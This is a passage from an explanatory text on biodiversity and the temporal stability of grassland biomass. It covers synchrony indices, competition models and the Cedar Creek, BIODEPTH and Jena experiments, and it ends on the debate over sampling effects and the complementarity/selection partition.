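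The performance-enhancing effect is closer to a financial option than to insurance, since an insurance policy doesn't normally raise the policyholder's average income. An option gives its holder the right to make a trade later, once the trade's value is clear. Similarly, the yield of the better grass in any year equals the yield of the dry-year grass plus any amount by which the wet-year grass exceeds it. That extra is never negative, and it grows as the two yields swing further apart. Variability is therefore an advantage when the best species takes over, but needs to be cancelled out when the species' shares are fixed.

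Economists who value biological insurance usually start from the risk premium, the amount of average income that a person would give up to remove uncertainty. *The Value of Biodiversity as an Insurance Device* defines the insurance value of biodiversity as the change in this premium when biodiversity changes slightly. A farmer who values income by its logarithm, a common model of moderate caution, would accept a guaranteed 92 grams in place of the wet-year grass's even chance of 140 or 60, so the risk premium is about 8 grams. The premium for the fixed mixture is only 0.5 grams, so adding the second grass has an insurance value of nearly 8 grams. It has no insurance value to a farmer who cares only about the average. Both farmers would gain from the 30 extra grams when the better grass takes over, but this definition of insurance value excludes that gain.

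In *Insurance value of biodiversity in the Anthropocene is the full resilience value*, Hahn, Sioen and colleagues (2023) contrast this economic definition with an ecological one, which counts the full value of an ecosystem's resilience without singling out anyone's attitude to risk. An estimate under one definition can't replace an estimate under the other. A risk-neutral government that used the economic definition would give biodiversity an insurance value of zero, even if losing biodiversity would greatly reduce future harvests.

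## Why totals become steadier while individual species become more erratic

Robert May's 1973 models and the field experiments concern different kinds of stability, so their results can both be true. May found that more complex food webs were less stable on average, but he counted a web as stable only if every population returned to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. The field experiments found steadier totals in plots with more species, and they measured only how much a total varied from year to year.

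Loreau and de Mazancourt note that May began to address this difference in 1974, but that no full theory followed in time to guide the experiments. In *Biodiversity: Population Versus Ecosystem Stability* (1996), Tilman reported both patterns in the same 207 grassland plots at Cedar Creek, where diversity steadied total biomass but not the populations of individual species.

### The synchrony index

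To connect the two levels, we need a measure of how closely the species rise and fall together. The mean correlation won't do, because it ignores how variable each species is. Loreau and de Mazancourt had proposed a better measure in 2008, the synchrony index φ:

φ = variance of the total / (sum of the species' standard deviations)²

The denominator is the variance the total would have if each species kept its standard deviation but all moved in perfect unison. The index is therefore 1 for perfect unison and 0 when the total never changes. For two equally variable grasses that fluctuate independently, it is 0.5. For n equally variable species with the same correlation r between every pair, φ = r + (1 − r)/n, which is 1 divided by the effective number of parts. φ falls as independent species join a community, so a low value doesn't show that species compensate for each other.

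Thibaut and colleagues used φ to link the variability of the total to that of its species. Let species i have mean mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and let M be the mean of the total.

1. By the definition of φ, the standard deviation of the total is √φ × Σσᵢ.
2. Dividing by M gives the CV of the total, √φ × Σσᵢ/M.
3. Each σᵢ/M equals (mᵢ/M) × (σᵢ/mᵢ), which is the species' share of the total, pᵢ, multiplied by its own CV.

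So

CV of the total = √φ × Σpᵢ·CVᵢ

The sum is the average CV of the species, weighted by abundance. This holds however unequal the species are and however they interact. Since φ can't exceed 1, the total's CV is never higher than this weighted average.

Weighting each species' CV by its average biomass can greatly change the estimated CV of the total. Suppose a common grass averages 90 grams per square metre with a CV of 0.1, and a scarce one averages 10 grams with a CV of 1. The simple average of the two CVs is 0.55, but the weighted average is only 0.19. If the grasses fluctuate independently, φ is 0.50 and the total has a CV of 0.13. Using the simple average in the same calculation would give 0.39.

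The identity shows how a total can become steadier while its species become more erratic. A field of one grass yields 400 grams on average with a CV of 0.4, and φ is 1 because there is only one species. Ten grasses then replace it, each with a mean of 40 grams and a CV of 0.8. If they fluctuate independently, φ is 0.1, and the CV of the total falls to 0.8 × √0.1, or about 0.25, even though each species is twice as variable as the original grass.

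When the average species CV doubles, φ has to fall below a quarter for the total to become steadier. Five grasses that fluctuate independently would be enough. If every pair had a correlation of 0.3, however, no number of grasses would be enough, because φ would never fall below 0.3, nor the CV of the total below 0.44. Thibaut and colleagues describe such a case in patches of boreal forest, where species fluctuated largely in step, and both the species and the total became more variable as diversity rose. In a grassland experiment they cite, species also became more variable, but φ fell from about 0.55 with two species to about 0.1 with sixty, and the total became steadier.

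Short experiments can overestimate φ. If newly sown species all start well below their eventual abundance, they grow together for the first few years and seem more synchronous than they will be later.

### What competition does to the species and to the total

When the exponent z is below 2, species become more erratic in mixtures partly because each is scarcer. Competition can make them even more erratic, usually without steadying the total, for reasons shown in Loreau and de Mazancourt's model.

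In the model, a species grows more slowly as its own biomass and that of its competitors increase. Each unit of a competitor's biomass slows its growth b times as much as a unit of its own, where b is less than 1. Weather raises or lowers growth at random in each time step, and so do chance births and deaths, which matter less in large populations. Suppose that all n species have the same parameters and that fluctuations are small. Then

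(CV of the total)² = (φₑE + D/T) / [g(2 − g)], where T = nK/[1 + (n − 1)b]

Here E is the variance that weather adds to a species' growth rate, and φₑ is the synchrony of the species' immediate responses to weather, not of their biomasses. D sets the strength of chance births and deaths, T is mean total biomass, g is the maximum growth rate, and K is the biomass that each species reaches alone. The strength of competition, b, appears only in the formula for T, so it can affect the CV of the total only by lowering T.

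The table applies the model to hypothetical species with K = 1,000, g = 1, E = 0.01 and D = 1, whose responses to weather are independent.

| Community | Total biomass | CV of each species | φ | CV of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ten species, no competition (b = 0) | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| Ten species, competition (b = 0.5) | 1,818 | 0.29 | 0.019 | 0.039 |

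Competition nearly triples the CV of each species and cuts φ by about four-fifths. If we leave out chance births and deaths, these changes cancel exactly, and the total has a CV of 0.032 with or without competition. When we include them, the total's CV differs slightly (0.033 versus 0.039) because competition lowers total biomass. The ten competing species still have a much steadier total than one species alone, mainly because they respond differently to the weather.

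The cancellation happens because the total and the species' shares of it return to normal at different speeds. With these parameters, a disturbance to total biomass disappears in one time step, with or without competition. An imbalance between two species also disappears in one step without competition, but with b = 0.5 only about 9% of it disappears in each step, because one species can fill another's space almost as well as the original occupant. The shares therefore drift for a long time, which makes each species more variable and less synchronous with the rest, but leaves the total unchanged because biomass only shifts from one species to another.

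Competition makes the total of these ten species slightly less steady, even though the average correlation between them is −0.09, close to the lowest possible for ten species. A negative correlation is therefore not evidence that competition steadies the total. Loreau and de Mazancourt found the same in a simulation of two unequal species. Strong competition changed the correlation between the two from 0.02 to −0.74, but it also raised the CV of their total from 0.028 to 0.043.

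But competition can steady the total when species differ in more than their responses to weather. It can do so by linking a fast-growing species, whose numbers tend to overshoot, to a slow-growing one, or by helping a steady species dominate an erratic one. In simulations where every parameter varied among species, weak competition often steadied the total in communities of few species. Competition made the total less steady in a larger share of communities as it grew stronger or as the number of species rose.

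### What does steady the total

Loreau and de Mazancourt propose three main mechanisms:

- Species respond differently to changes in conditions such as temperature and rainfall. This always steadies the total in their model.
- Species recover from disturbances at different speeds. This works under narrower conditions, and rarely does better than a community in which every species grows at the same intermediate rate.
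- Species compete less strongly with each other, for example because they use different resources. Total biomass is then higher, so chance births and deaths matter less. They expect this to be especially important in small plots, which are typical of biodiversity experiments.

The total also becomes steadier if naturally steady species come to dominate, and less steady if erratic ones do. Predators, differences between places and changes in individual behaviour may matter too, but the model leaves them out.

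In *Stabilizing effects of biodiversity arise from species-specific dynamics rather than interspecific interactions*, Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the role of interactions with data from 34 grassland experiments in Europe and North America. They added up the yearly yields of species grown alone to estimate how a mixture would fluctuate if its species didn't affect each other, and compared this estimate with the real mixture. Suppose the monocultures have an average CV of 0.40, their combined record has a CV of 0.24, and the real mixture has a CV of 0.22. The species' separate dynamics then reduce the CV by 40%, while their interactions reduce it by only about a further 8%.

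In the experiments, most of the steadying effect came from dynamics the species already showed when grown alone. Interactions made species more variable but less synchronous, and these two effects largely offset each other, much as the model predicts. But interactions that increased productivity tended to make the total steadier.

These results don't establish that different responses to weather were responsible, because populations in monocultures also fluctuate through chance births and deaths. *Consistently positive effect of species diversity on ecosystem, but not population, temporal stability* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier synthesis of grassland experiments, by Gross and colleagues (2014), in which responses to the environment did not contribute to the stability of the total. But studies of natural communities have often found that such responses are the main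 cause of asynchrony. Xu and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the communities or from the methods of analysis.

### Whether diversity makes populations less stable

The effect of diversity on individual populations is much less clear than its effect on totals. According to Thibaut and colleagues, Campbell, Murphy and Romanuk found in a 2011 review that diversity stabilised populations in some studies and destabilised them in a comparable number of others.

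Xu and colleagues combined 147 estimates of diversity's effect on the stability of totals with 65 estimates of its effect on the stability of populations. Totals were consistently steadier with more species. Diversity had no significant overall effect on populations, but it made them less stable in experiments and on land, and more stable in observational studies and in water. Most experiments were on land and most observational studies were aquatic, so the analysis can't separate the effect of habitat from that of study design. Xu and colleagues suggest that diverse aquatic communities contain more weak feeding links, which can dampen the swings that strong links between predators and prey produce.

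The relationship between richness and population stability also depends on how each is measured. Pan, Hautier and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities*, analysed 8,243 vegetation plots on five continents, none of them part of a biodiversity experiment. They measured richness and population stability in two ways each, and calculated the correlation between richness and stability in each of up to 84 datasets. The table gives the mean correlations, where a negative value means that populations were less stable in richer plots.

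| Measure of species richness | All species count equally | Species weighted by abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per year | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Total number recorded over all years | −0.18 | −0.21 |

The unweighted measure, which counts every species equally, depends largely on rare species, and these tended to be more abundant and steadier in plots with a higher average richness. The weighted measure depends mostly on dominant species, which tended to be less abundant in richer plots. The identity for the total uses the weighted measure, but the unweighted one would be more useful to a conservationist concerned about rare plants.

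Some of the difference between the rows is arithmetical, because a species that keeps disappearing and returning adds to the number recorded over all years and also has a highly variable population. All four correlations are weak, and plots with more species may also differ from the others in soil or history, so the figures don't show that adding species would make any particular population less stable.

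The effect of species richness on the stability of individual species can also change with time. *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment* reports that richness lowered population stability during the first decade but had little or no effect on it by the second. Richness strongly increased asynchrony throughout. A short experiment might therefore overstate how much richness destabilizes individual species in the long run.

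### Depending on one species

A mixture's steadier total helps only those who can switch between its species. A livestock farmer who cuts the whole field for hay benefits, but someone who harvests seed from one of the grasses doesn't, and neither does an insect that feeds only on that grass. In the earlier example, growing ten grasses instead of one lowered the CV of the total from 0.40 to 0.25, but each of the ten had a CV of 0.8. If yields follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards occasional very good years, the seed harvester's grass falls below half its average yield about one year in four. When a single grass filled the field, it would have done so about one year in eighteen.

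A steady total can also hide variation in the part that people use. Suppose livestock eat one plant, which yields 120, 80, 120 and 80 grams over four years, and avoid another, which yields 80, 120, 80 and 120. Total biomass is 200 grams every year and φ is 0, but the fodder supply still has a CV of 0.2.

Even the hay farmer has some reason to care about the separate species, because the total stays steady only if enough of them remain. Other things being equal, a population that fluctuates more widely is more likely to die out. If seven of the ten grasses disappeared and the remaining three filled the field, each still with a CV of 0.8, the CV of the total would rise to 0.46, making the field less reliable than when it held only the original grass.

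## The Cedar Creek grassland experiments and their European counterparts

Two studies at Cedar Creek, which people often confuse, supplied much of the field evidence that species-rich grassland is more stable. In the first, David Tilman and his colleagues added nitrogen at various rates to 207 plots of existing grassland, which changed how many species grew in each plot. In the second, they sowed 168 plots with assigned numbers of species. The second study is stronger evidence that diversity itself stabilised total plant biomass, because the researchers set the number of species directly.

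### The nitrogen plots

Some of the nitrogen plots were in native grassland and others in fields still regrowing after disturbance. In 1987 and 1988 the area had its worst drought in 50 years. Tilman and Downing (1994), in *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands*, found that plots with more species before the drought kept more of their production during it and recovered more fully afterwards. The relationship was curved, so losing a species mattered more in a plot that had few to begin with.

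They measured resistance by the relative rate at which biomass changed, so a more resistant plot has a rate closer to zero. A rate of −0.5 a year leaves a plot with about 61% of its biomass after one year, and a rate of −1 leaves about 37%.

Tilman's 1996 paper covered 11 years that included ordinary variation in climate as well as the drought, and he later extended the record to 1984–1997. Richer plots had a lower CV of total biomass over the whole period, and also when he excluded the drought years of 1987 and 1988. The association remained after he adjusted for up to 20 other variables.

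But nitrogen affects which species grow and how much they yield, as well as the number of species, so a species-poor plot usually differed from a species-rich one in several ways. Statistical adjustment removes the effect of these differences only if the researcher has measured the right ones and modelled them correctly. Tilman accepted that a study without direct control of diversity "will always be open to alternative interpretations". Cedar Creek is also a single site. Bertuol-Garcia (2026) reports that plant diversity and functional composition only partly explain short-term drought resistance in grasslands worldwide, and that long-term aridity matters a great deal.

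### Assigning the number of species

The Cedar Creek group had already sown different numbers of species in plots of 3 by 3 metres. According to Tilman, Isbell and Cowles (2014), in *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Functioning*, this was the first replicated field experiment of its kind to produce results. By the second year, plants in plots with more species covered more of the ground and left less nitrate in the soil. The larger experiment, BigBio, used plots of 9 by 9 metres, and Zhao and colleagues later reanalysed it.

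Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, describe its design and its first decade of stability results. The 168 plots shared a seven-hectare field, and the researchers assigned each plot at random to one of five levels of diversity:

| Species sown | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plots | 39 | 35 | 29 | 30 | 35 |

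They then drew the species for each plot at random from a pool of 18 perennials: four warm-season grasses, four cool-season grasses, four legumes, four other herbs and two woody species. Every plot, regardless of how many species it had, received 10 grams of seed per square metre in May 1994 and another 5 grams in May 1995, divided equally by weight among its species.

Drawing species at random kept the researchers from giving the richer plots better species, since each species was equally likely to appear in any plot at a given level. But it left little variety among the richest plots. The pool had only 18 species, so any two 16-species plots shared at least 14, and the 35 plots at this level were nearly copies of one mixture, whereas the monocultures sampled the differences between species.

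The researchers kept the plots at their assigned diversity by weeding three or four times a year, pulling weeds while they were small to disturb the soil as little as possible. They also burned every plot each spring before growth began. Burning nearly eliminated the woody species from the mixtures, so Tilman, Reich and Knops left five woody monocultures out of the analysis.

Each August the researchers clipped four narrow strips in every plot, in a different place each year, then dried and weighed the living plants. The strips were 3 metres long until 1999 and 6 metres long from 2000. To keep the sampling effort equal, they used only two of the longer strips per plot when analysing total biomass. Each annual figure therefore came from 1.2 square metres, about 1.5% of the plot. From 2001 they also sorted one strip per plot by species, which gave them five years of data on individual populations.

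### Results from 1996 to 2005

Over the decade, growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold, and the average daily high temperature ranged from 21.5 to 24.4 °C.

Biomass in the richer plots also tended to rise over the decade, which makes stability harder to measure. A plot that yields 200, 250, 300, 350 and 400 grams in five successive years has a temporal stability of only 4.2, even though its biomass never falls. Tilman, Reich and Knops therefore fitted a trend to each plot's biomass and divided the plot's mean by the standard deviation of the departures from that trend.

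On this measure, the 16-species plots were on average about 70% more stable than the monocultures, meaning their CV was roughly 40% lower. Diversity also had a significant effect when the researchers calculated stability without detrending, over separate two- or five-year periods. With five-year periods, the effect was stronger in 2001–05 than in 1996–2000, so a shorter experiment would have underestimated it.

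Individual species were less stable in plots with more species, as in the nitrogen plots. Total biomass was also steadier in plots with more root mass, probably because roots store nutrients and energy that perennials can use in a poor year. Plots with legumes were somewhat less steady, and the amount of weeds made no detectable difference. The number of species still had a significant effect after the researchers controlled for roots and legumes.

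The data for 2001–05 helped to separate the three effects that Tilman had described in 1999:

- **Averaging:** variance rose with mean abundance to the power z = 1.60. For a given total biomass, the summed variances fell as the number of species rose.
- **Overyielding:** plots with 16 species had on average 180% more biomass than monocultures, or 2.8 times as much. This is a large difference, since high-diversity mixtures across hundreds of studies are about twice as productive as monocultures, according to the 2014 review.
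- **Covariance:** the summed covariances did not change significantly with the number of species.

Tilman, Reich and Knops concluded that averaging and overyielding, rather than compensation between species, made total plant biomass steadier in richer plots.

### Why the gain was smaller than the formula predicts

The averaging formula predicts that 16 equally abundant, independent species will be 16^((z−1)/2) times as stable as one species. At z = 1.60 this is a 2.3-fold gain, but the observed gain was 1.7-fold.

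Overyielding widens the gap. When z is below 2, a higher total biomass also makes the total steadier, by a factor of 2.8^(1−z/2), or 1.23. Multiplying the two gives a predicted gain of about 2.8, which matches the biomass ratio only by coincidence. The table shows how far each of two assumptions would have to fail on its own to lower the prediction to 1.7.

| | Without overyielding | With overyielding |
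|---|---|---|
| Predicted gain for 16 equal, independent species | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Number of equal, independent species that would give 1.7 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Correlation between every pair of 16 equal species that would give 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The species were not equally abundant. The steadiest plot had 16 sown species, but about seven of them supplied 90% of its biomass in 2005, and those seven may not have had equal shares. Unequal abundance could therefore account for much of the gap. The relative importance of richness, evenness and dominance is still debated, at least under extreme climate events (Ajowele and Darst, 2026).

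Whether the species fluctuated independently is harder to judge. The lack of any trend in the summed covariances suggests that they did not vary strongly together, but a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.12 would be enough to explain the shortfall. Five annual harvests are too few to distinguish correlations that small from zero for any one pair of species. The species could therefore have shared a slight response to good and bad summers that the test did not detect.

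The formula also assumes that every species has the same variance at a given abundance. There is some evidence against this at Cedar Creek, where species especially prone to chance fluctuations made up more of the biomass in plots with more species.

The 1.7-fold gain covers all ten years, whereas z and the biomass ratio come from the last five, when diversity had a stronger effect on stability. Part of the shortfall may arise because the prediction is for established plots, while the measured gain includes their early years. The comparison supports averaging as one cause of the steadier totals, but it is too rough to show how much of the gain came from averaging.

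### BIODEPTH: eight sites in Europe

An experiment at one site cannot show whether the effect depends on local soil, climate or species, so the BIODEPTH project sowed grassland plots at eight European sites, from Sweden to Portugal and Greece. In *General stabilizing effects of plant diversity on grassland productivity through population asynchrony* (2010), Hector, Hautier and colleagues analysed three years of harvests from the project's 480 plots. Each plot held between one and 32 species from up to three functional groups (grasses, legumes and other herbs). The researchers sowed nearly every monoculture and mixture in two identical plots, which let them separate the effect of species number from that of a particular combination of species.

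The table gives the average change in the CV, in percentage points, each time the number of species doubled.

| What varied over time | Change in CV per doubling | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass of the whole community | −5.2 | −9.3 to −1.2 |
| Biomass of a functional group | +1.4 | −2.3 to +5.2 |
| Biomass of a single species | +11.1 | +7.5 to +14.6 |

As at Cedar Creek, the total became steadier while individual species became more erratic. Functional groups showed no clear trend. This suggests that much of the averaging happened among species within a group, so a plot with one grass, one legume and one other herb would not get the full benefit.

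The size of the effect varied between sites, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points around the mean change of −5.2. If the effects at such sites follow a bell curve, about one site in ten would have no stabilizing effect or a destabilizing one. Average CVs also varied between different combinations of the same number of species, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points, about as much as the average effect of doubling the number of species three times. A field sown with four well-chosen species could easily be steadier than one sown with sixteen chosen at random.

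Hector and colleagues tested three explanations for the steadier totals. Communities that overyielded more had lower CVs, which supports overyielding as a cause. They tested asynchrony only in the two-species mixtures, because the average correlation between species tends towards zero in larger communities. In those mixtures, the CV of the total fell by about 11 points for each drop of 1 in the correlation. They could not tell whether the asynchrony came from different responses to the weather or from competition.

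The remaining explanation was that species with high yields in monoculture came to dominate the mixtures, as the performance-enhancing effect in Yachi and Loreau's model requires. Hector and colleagues found no relationship between this tendency and the CV. Three years may have been too short to detect one, since Isbell and colleagues did find better species taking over as conditions changed in an 18-year experiment.

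Three harvests give only a rough coefficient of variation for any single plot, so the BIODEPTH result relies on the large number of plots. Longer records from some sites show similar patterns, as long as weeding continued.

Although every species in the sown plots started with a similar share, within three years a few species dominated these plots about as much as a few species do in natural grassland. Hector and colleagues compared the most diverse plots at five of the sites with natural grassland nearby and found no significant difference in how evenly biomass was spread among species.

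### Jena and the search for mechanisms

*Predicting ecosystem stability from community composition and biodiversity* (de Mazancourt, Isbell and colleagues, 2013) used long records from four grassland experiments to find out which mechanisms link diversity to stability. The records came from the Jena Experiment in Germany, Wageningen in the Netherlands, Texas, and Cedar Creek. Researchers at all four sites had maintained the assigned diversity by hand-weeding for at least eight years.

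De Mazancourt and colleagues extended the model of competing species from Loreau and de Mazancourt's work and added a term for errors in measuring biomass:

(CV of the total)² = φₑE + D/T + OΣpᵢ²/n

As before, φₑ is the synchrony of the species' immediate responses to weather, and T is mean total biomass. E is the strength of weather effects and D is the strength of chance births and deaths, both now averaged over the species and scaled by their growth rates. O is the variance of the measurement error, pᵢ is species i's share of the biomass, and n is the number of samples taken in a plot each year. Having more species can make measured total biomass more stable by lowering φₑ, raising T or lowering the sum of the squared shares.

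The researchers used monocultures to estimate how each species responded to weather and chance. They took only the species' average abundances from the mixtures, so they could predict how variable a mixture would be without using its record of fluctuations. The table shows how much of the difference in CV between plots this prediction explained, and how much the number of species explained.

| Site | Prediction alone | Number of species alone | Both together |
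|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Creek | 22% | 19% | 26% |
| Wageningen | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| Jena | 37% | 25% | 49% |
| Texas | 75% | 13% | 77% |

In Texas, the properties and abundances of the species in a plot predicted its variability far better than the number of species did. At Cedar Creek, the two predictors together explained only about a quarter of the variation. De Mazancourt and colleagues suggest several reasons, including short records, few monocultures and their assumption that a species' abundance in one year does not affect its competitors in the next. The prediction also ranked plots more accurately than it estimated their CVs. The monocultures could have inflated its success, because they were used to make the prediction and were also among the plots used to test it, but the prediction remained significant without them at every site except Wageningen.

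The researchers then traced how the number of species affected the CV through each part of the formula:

| Ways in which more species steadied the measured total | Cedar Creek | Jena | Wageningen | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less synchronized responses to weather | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Yes |
| Higher biomass, so chance mattered less | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller measurement error | Yes | Yes | Not estimated | Not estimated |

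Higher biomass was the only mechanism found at all four sites. At Cedar Creek and in Texas, part of this benefit disappeared because species more prone to chance fluctuations made up a larger share of the more diverse plots.

The evidence for the insurance hypothesis was weaker. At all four sites, species in richer plots responded to weather less synchronously, so insurance was possible. But it contributed detectably to stability only in Texas. At Jena, weather was a significant source of variability, yet differences in how species responded to it did not detectably explain the benefit of diversity. These results are weak evidence against the hypothesis, since a record of 8 to 13 years contains few severe summers.

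### When a steadier measurement looks like a steadier field

Researchers estimate a plot's biomass by clipping small strips, which may happen to cross dense or sparse patches. If each species has its own patches, the resulting sampling errors partly cancel in a mixture, so its measured total varies less than that of a single-species plot even if its true total does not.

Suppose that a monoculture and an equal mixture of 16 species both have a true CV of 0.20, and that one strip gives each species' biomass with an independent error of 30%.

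1. Averaging four strips halves the error for the monoculture to 15%.
2. In the mixture, averaging over 16 species reduces the error by a further factor of four, to 3.75%.
3. The variances of the true fluctuations and the errors add up, so the measured CV is √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25 for the monoculture and √(0.20² + 0.0375²) = 0.20 for the mixture.

The mixture then looks about 23% more stable, although the two plots are equally stable. If such errors contributed to the 1.7-fold gain at Cedar Creek, the true gain was smaller, which widens the gap between theory and observation.

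Measurement error was the most important of the three terms in explaining differences in CV between the Cedar Creek plots. But the number of species explained only 8% of the variation in this error at Cedar Creek and 2% at Jena, so de Mazancourt and colleagues thought the error probably played a minor part in the effect of diversity. They also argued that a mixture gains some real stability by evening out patches in the field. This is true for someone who harvests a small patch, but not for a farmer who cuts the whole field and so has no sampling error to reduce.

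Chance births and deaths also largely average out over a whole farm, so differences in how species respond to weather should matter more there than in these small plots. Loreau, in *Biodiversity and stability of ecological systems*, cites forest simulations with a different balance of causes. Asynchrony between species strongly stabilized the simulated forests, mostly through the species' responses to small disturbances, while chance births and deaths had a weak effect. Results from small weeded grassland plots may therefore not show which mechanism will matter elsewhere.

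Management can also change the diversity that keeps a meadow stable, because farmers don't weed to maintain a fixed number of species. Herion (2026), in *Climate variability reduces biomass stability in species-rich grasslands, depending on management*, found that averaging generally contributed most to steady biomass. At the spring peak it contributed less in grazed pastures than in mown meadows, because grazing removed less biomass and the pastures lost species. Removing little biomass can help grassland resist variable weather, but the loss of species may cancel that advantage over the long term.

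## Sampling effects, hidden treatments and the order in which species are lost

A researcher cannot add diversity to a plot without adding particular species, each with its own height, roots and growth rate. Huston (1997), in *Hidden treatments in ecological experiments*, argued that ecologists had credited diversity with effects that really came from these accompanying changes. He called an unrecognised cause of this kind a hidden treatment, and described three that could mislead biodiversity experiments:

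- The researcher changes some condition, such as the supply of a nutrient, to create plots with different numbers of species, and that condition itself affects the result.
- The richer plots contain species that someone chose, deliberately or not, for attributes that affect the result.
- The researcher draws species at random, which makes richer plots likelier to contain a species with a dominant effect, such as one that casts dense shade or fixes nitrogen.

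Huston re-examined three types of experiment. He concluded that hidden treatments had altered plant biomass and productivity, and that these changes explained the reported gains in productivity, nutrient use and stability.

The first objection applies to the nitrogen plots at Cedar Creek, because fertiliser changed more there than the number of species. Suppose a drought cuts the biomass of a fertilised plot with five species from 600 grams per square metre to 200, and that of an unfertilised plot with fifteen species from 200 to 120. The plot with fifteen species has kept 60% of its biomass and the plot with five has kept 33%. The same could happen if both plots had ten species, because the lush growth on the fertilised plot needs more water.

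The sown experiments avoid this objection, because the researchers set the number of species without fertilising some plots more than others. They also largely avoid the second objection, because the researchers chose each plot's species at random. But choosing species at random creates Huston's third hidden treatment.

Sowing can also introduce hidden treatments. Guo (2011), in *Seed size- and density-related hidden treatments in common biodiversity experiments*, re-analysed four experiments and found that the more diverse plots had received more seeds, which contributed "to some degree" to their productivity.

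### The sampling effect

BigBio, the larger sown experiment at Cedar Creek, had a pool of 18 species. A random draw of one species has a 6% chance of including any particular member of the pool, and a draw of sixteen has an 89% chance. If one species grows much better than the rest and takes over wherever it occurs, the richer plots will yield more on average even if no species benefits from the presence of another. This is the sampling effect. Aarssen (1997) put the problem in the title of a short critique, *High productivity in grassland ecosystems: effected by species diversity or productive species?*

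Suppose four grasses yield 100, 200, 300 and 400 grams when grown alone, and the most productive grass in a plot always displaces the others.

| Grasses sown | Average yield over all possible draws | Lowest yield | Highest yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 333 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 375 | 300 | 400 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The sampling effect alone raises the average yield as the number of grasses increases, but it can't make a mixture yield more than the best monoculture. If some mixtures clearly yield more, the sampling effect can't be the whole explanation.

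Ecologists disagreed about whether the sampling effect counts as an effect of diversity. In *Is "sampling effect" a problem for experiments investigating biodiversity–ecosystem function relationships?* (1999), David Wardle treated it as an artefact of experimental design, because natural communities are not random draws from the available species. Tilman counted it as one of two ways diversity raises productivity, the other being that a more varied set of species makes fuller use of a varied habitat. In his view, a region that loses species is less likely to keep the productive ones, and the resulting drop in productivity is a real effect of losing diversity.

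Some critics go further and argue on theoretical grounds that the number of species cannot cause anything an ecosystem does. Grace, Loreau and Schmid (2022), in *A graphical causal model for resolving species identity effects*, reply that this conclusion rests on errors of logic. In the table above, how the species are chosen matters more than what the effect is called. Someone who picks grasses without knowing their yields does better, on average, with four than with one, but someone who knows the yields needs only the best grass.

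The dominant effect can also come from a group of species. Legumes fix nitrogen, which fertilises their neighbours, and plots with more species are more likely to contain legumes. Critics of BIODEPTH, the experiment at eight European sites, suggested that this explained its results. Hector and colleagues (2007) replied that legumes played an important part, but that the patterns did not generally fit a sampling effect for legumes. They also rejected the idea that the gains were temporary and would last only until some species drove out others. The plots mostly kept their species over the three years, and the link between diversity and productivity generally grew stronger.

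### Splitting a gain in yield into two parts

In *Partitioning selection and complementarity in biodiversity experiments*, Loreau and Hector (2001) proposed a way to measure how much of a mixture's gain comes from dominance by productive species. Their method compares each species' yield in the mixture with its yield alone. For example, one grass yields 400 grams alone and another yields 200, while a half-and-half mixture yields 280 grams of the first and 90 of the second.

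1. If each grass produced half of what it produces alone, the mixture would yield 200 + 100 = 300 grams. It yields 370, so the gain is 70.
2. The first grass produces 0.70 of its yield alone and the second 0.45. Compared with the expected 0.50, the changes are +0.20 and −0.05, which average 0.075.
3. The complementarity effect is the number of species times the average change times the average monoculture yield: 2 × 0.075 × 300 = 45 grams.
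4. The selection effect is the number of species times the covariance between the changes and the monoculture yields. The covariance is 12.5, so the selection effect is 25 grams.

In symbols, with ΔRY for the change in a species' relative yield, M for its monoculture yield and n for the number of species,

Gain = n × mean(ΔRY) × mean(M) + n × cov(ΔRY, M)

The complementarity effect is positive if the species, on average, do better than their expected share. That can happen because they use different resources or because one helps another. The selection effect is positive if the species with high monoculture yields gain the most. Here are four possible results for the same two grasses:

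| Yields in the mixture | Total | Complementarity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 + 90 | 370 | 45 | 25 |
| 240 + 120 | 360 | 60 | 0 |
| 400 + 0 | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 + 200 | 200 | 0 | −100 |

The third row shows a pure sampling effect, where the productive grass takes over. In the last row the poor grass takes over, and selection lowers the yield. "Sampling effect" and "selection effect" are therefore not interchangeable, as Hector, Bell and colleagues point out in *The analysis of biodiversity experiments*. A sampling effect comes from the odds of including a productive species, so it applies to a whole set of plots, whereas a selection effect belongs to a single mixture and can be positive or negative.

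In the first row both effects are positive, yet the mixture yields 30 grams less than the first grass alone. This can happen because the partition measures the gain over the average monoculture. That standard is sensible when nobody knows which species will do best, but it is lenient when a farmer already knows.

Loreau and Hector later explained that they designed the partition to test Huston's suggestion that selection could account for the whole effect of diversity. In BigBio, selection was important early on but could not explain all of it. Complementarity grew over the first decade as mixtures took in and retained more nitrogen.

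### The dispute over the partition

Pillai and Gouhier (2018), in *Not even wrong*, criticized both the partition and the baseline behind it. Without denying that richer plots usually yield more, they first objected that ecologists should largely expect this. Species that live together for long usually differ in the resources they use, so each hinders its own kind more than the others, and together they should produce more than the average monoculture. Finding such a gain is therefore, in part, only further evidence that the species can coexist.

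They proposed a stricter baseline that predicts the yield of larger mixtures from the yields of pairs. Suppose three grasses each yield 300 grams alone, and any two grown together yield 200 grams each. Each gram of a neighbour then reduces a grass's yield by half a gram, since 300 − 0.5 × 200 = 200. With all three grasses together, the same rule predicts 150 grams each, or 450 in total. If the real mixture yields 420 grams, that is 120 more than the average monoculture but 30 less than the prediction from pairs.

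Pillai and Gouhier found this pattern throughout their simulations, which used estimates of how strongly the species in BIODEPTH affected each other. The effect of diversity was positive at every level of diversity when compared with the average monoculture, but always negative when compared with the prediction from pairs.

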